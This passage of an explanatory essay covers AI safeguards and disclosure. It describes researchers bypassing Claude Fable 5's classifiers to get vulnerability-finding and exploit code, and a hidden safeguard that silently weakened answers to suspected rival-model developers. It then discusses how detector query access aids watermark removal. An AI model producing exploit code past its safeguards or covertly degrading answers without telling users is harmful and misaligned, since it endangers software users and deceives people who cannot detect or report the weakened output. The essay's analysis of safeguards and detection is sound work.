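That condition did not hold for Anthropic in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government then restricted foreign nationals' access to the model on 12 June, three days after its release. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique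 in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

The underlying cause was the model's ability to find software flaws, an ability defenders also need. Anthropic kept the ability and blocked more requests. The new classifier wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often than the old one.

Anthropic's main protection against narrow bypasses is what it calls a safety margin: it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass gives an attacker access only to those requests. Anthropic says the Amazon technique was a bypass of this kind. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison because the models are generally available.

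A prober also learns less from a wide margin, because blocking starts some distance from the requests that Anthropic really fears. However, a wide margin also catches harmless requests from ordinary users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model in launch week, but later got a normal answer. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic Unveils Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

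### Telling users when a layer has acted

Fable 5's safeguard against the development of rival models was different because it at first worked without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now calls this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and has apologised.

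The original argument has some merit, since a layer you can't see is hard to target. But users could not have checked the claim about false positives, because they can't report a wrongly weakened answer if they don't know it was weakened. Fortune reported that the only notice was a paragraph in a 319-page document.

Since Anthropic made the safeguard visible, flagged requests have gone to an Opus model, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. Users can turn off switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

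The notice is useful partly because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. Someone could ask an innocent question and be blocked because of a web page the model had just opened. Without a notice, that person would be unlikely to work out why the answer was worse, much like the developers who triggered OpenAI's repetition filter with blank space in their documents.

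Developers get more detail than ordinary users. According to Anthropic's programming guide, the policy area that accompanies a refusal also lets them tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Zhang and colleagues could make that distinction only because they ran the filter and the model themselves. Developers still have to trust the label, and they can't rule out that another layer acted without one.

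An attacker can also learn from each notice whether an attempt worked. Anthropic makes such attempts more expensive by charging for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything. These are refusals related to biology, frontier model development, and *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's output. Anthropic chose these categories because its false positive rates are lowest there. That limits unfair charges, but users still pay when one of these classifiers wrongly flags a harmless request.

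### Opening the detector to everyone

People can also learn from a watermark detector that a layer has acted. Journalists and buyers of stock photographs can't use the watermark without the detector's results, but anyone trying to remove a watermark needs those results too.

Google at first limited access to its SynthID detector. In May 2025 it gave an early version to journalists, media professionals and researchers. A year later it still offered no public detection API, which would have let anyone's software run checks automatically. Instead, it prepared an API for trusted business partners. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026), a news report, attributes the lack of a public API to the risk that easy scans could help people evade the watermark. This is the reporter's explanation, but it fits the SynthID team's advice to limit queries.

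In October 2026, Google opened the detector to the public worldwide. It now belongs to a group of tools with different coverage:

| Tool | Output it covers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's images, video and audio | Signed-in users |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's images and audio | The public, with an API since July 2026 |
| SynthID Detector | Images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
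| Google's Content Detection API | Images from Google's and other popular models | Businesses |

Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that people had to use separate tools for Google's and OpenAI's marks before October. A Google representative told Simons that people can't use the new detector without one of the three accounts. Rijo reports that the site bans bulk checks, limits daily use and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. These limits slow down anyone using the detector to guide an attack, but somebody with many accounts could get more guesses.

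OpenAI's choices affect how well Google's query limits work. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced an API for organisations to build checks into their own software. If that API allows many more queries than Google's site and looks for a closely related mark, an attacker would have little reason to use Google's site. Neither company has said how similar the marks are.

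### What outsiders can now check

An outsider can now edit a marked picture and see whether Google's detector still finds the mark. Nobody published such a test of the April removal tool, though the daily limits would only slow one down, not prevent it. Constantin notes that Reuters tested Meta's detector this way in July and found that it missed cropped versions of images from Meta's own generator.

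People can also upload a flat picture from Gemini. A positive result would be good evidence that Google marks at least some flat pictures, which Aloshdenny's enhanced images could not establish. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the picture might have no mark or one too faint for confident detection.

A positive result reveals less about a picture's history than many users will assume. It can mean that AI made the whole picture or that someone used AI to edit it, and the file may have changed since then. According to Rijo, the site's own guidance also warns that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, and that in very rare cases the detector flags unmarked content.

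Google has published no error rate for the site, so "very rare" could mean many things. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an outsider would have to test about 3,000 unmarked images and get no false alarms. At Google's quota of ten image checks a day in the Gemini app, that would take one person 300 days.

### A thousand false alarms in a million checks

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but suppose people check a million unmarked images:

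1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms

Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app already handle more than a million requests a day, though many of those files presumably carry a mark. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O at the 0.1% rate, and the public detector's rate may be lower.

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how many uploads carry a mark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked images across the harshest versions of ordinary edits. At those rates, if one upload in ten is marked, a million checks produce about 99,720 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so 99% of alarms are correct. That share falls to 91% if one upload in a hundred is marked, and to about half if one in a thousand is. A news desk that checks mostly genuine photographs should be warier of an alarm than a website full of AI art.

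To set the false positive rate, Gowal and colleagues compare each new image, as described earlier, with a *calibration set* of images whose status the company knows. The result is a *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + the number of unmarked calibration images scoring at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of unmarked images in the set. The added ones count the new image itself. If it is unmarked and of the same kind as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. Its chance of getting a *p*-value of 0.1% or less is then at most 0.1%, and the company needs no theory about how scores are distributed.

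The size of the calibration set limits how strict an alarm can be. With 999 unmarked images, a new image gets a p-value of 0.1% only if it outscores them all. With 99, the lowest possible p-value is 1%, so Google could never justify an alarm at the 0.1% level. A set of photographs may also be a poor guide to how the detector scores pixel art. Google can change the set without retraining the detector, so a poorly chosen set is one of the easier faults to fix.

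The option to abstain helps with scores in the middle. The company calculates a second *p*-value from marked images, counting those that score no higher than the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of unmarked images score at least as high as the new image and 9% of marked images score no higher. Calling every image with at least that score marked would produce 20,000 false alarms per million unmarked images instead of 1,000, while calling every image up to that score unmarked would miss 9% of marked images. The company can avoid both errors by answering "unclear", though some users then get no answer.

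The public site gives only two results, "Watermark detected" and "Watermark not detected". The second evidently has to cover unclear cases too, so a user can't tell a picture with a damaged watermark from one that never had a watermark.

### One watermark for several companies

The SynthID team argues that watermarks are most useful when as few systems as possible cover as much content as possible. A journalist checking a suspicious picture doesn't want to try a different website for every AI company. InfoQ (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs among SynthID's adopters, and Google says Apple will follow. ElevenLabs, though an adopter, was missing from the list of supported companies when the public detector opened.

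Sharing the system also means one fault could affect several companies. If their encoders share a weakness, a removal tool developed on OpenAI's pictures might also work on Google's, and each company would have to install a new encoder to protect its new pictures. A badly calibrated detector could produce false alarms about all of them.

Google developed SynthID-O separately for partners, and it isn't clear how much it shares with the version Google uses itself. A flaw in SynthID-O may therefore not exist in Google's version, but attacks often carry over between similar models, as they do from imitations to the original. Google also depends on any partner that runs the encoder to keep its own pairs of marked and unmarked pictures private.

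OpenAI has a partial backup, because it also attaches signed C2PA records to its pictures. These records are easy to lose, but a weakness in SynthID would not help anyone forge their signatures.

### What a provider could disclose, and to whom

Google could publish much of what the public needs to know without releasing any weights, including the detector's false positive rate, how it measured that rate, and the kinds of picture it leaves unmarked. The SynthID paper comes close to this. It explains the training method and the main defences, and gives detailed error rates for SynthID-O, but none for the version that marks Google's own pictures.

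A company can give more sensitive access to people it can identify and hold to conditions. Google did this with its detector, starting with selected journalists and researchers. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before release. It also says it will share the new safeguards it builds after a serious bypass. Security researchers outside government can submit possible bypasses of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

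Companies can also describe how serious a bypass is without explaining how to do it. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. A published score would let customers judge the danger, but they would have to trust whoever assigned it.

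Private testing has the same weakness. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong", but its announcement includes no figures from those tests.
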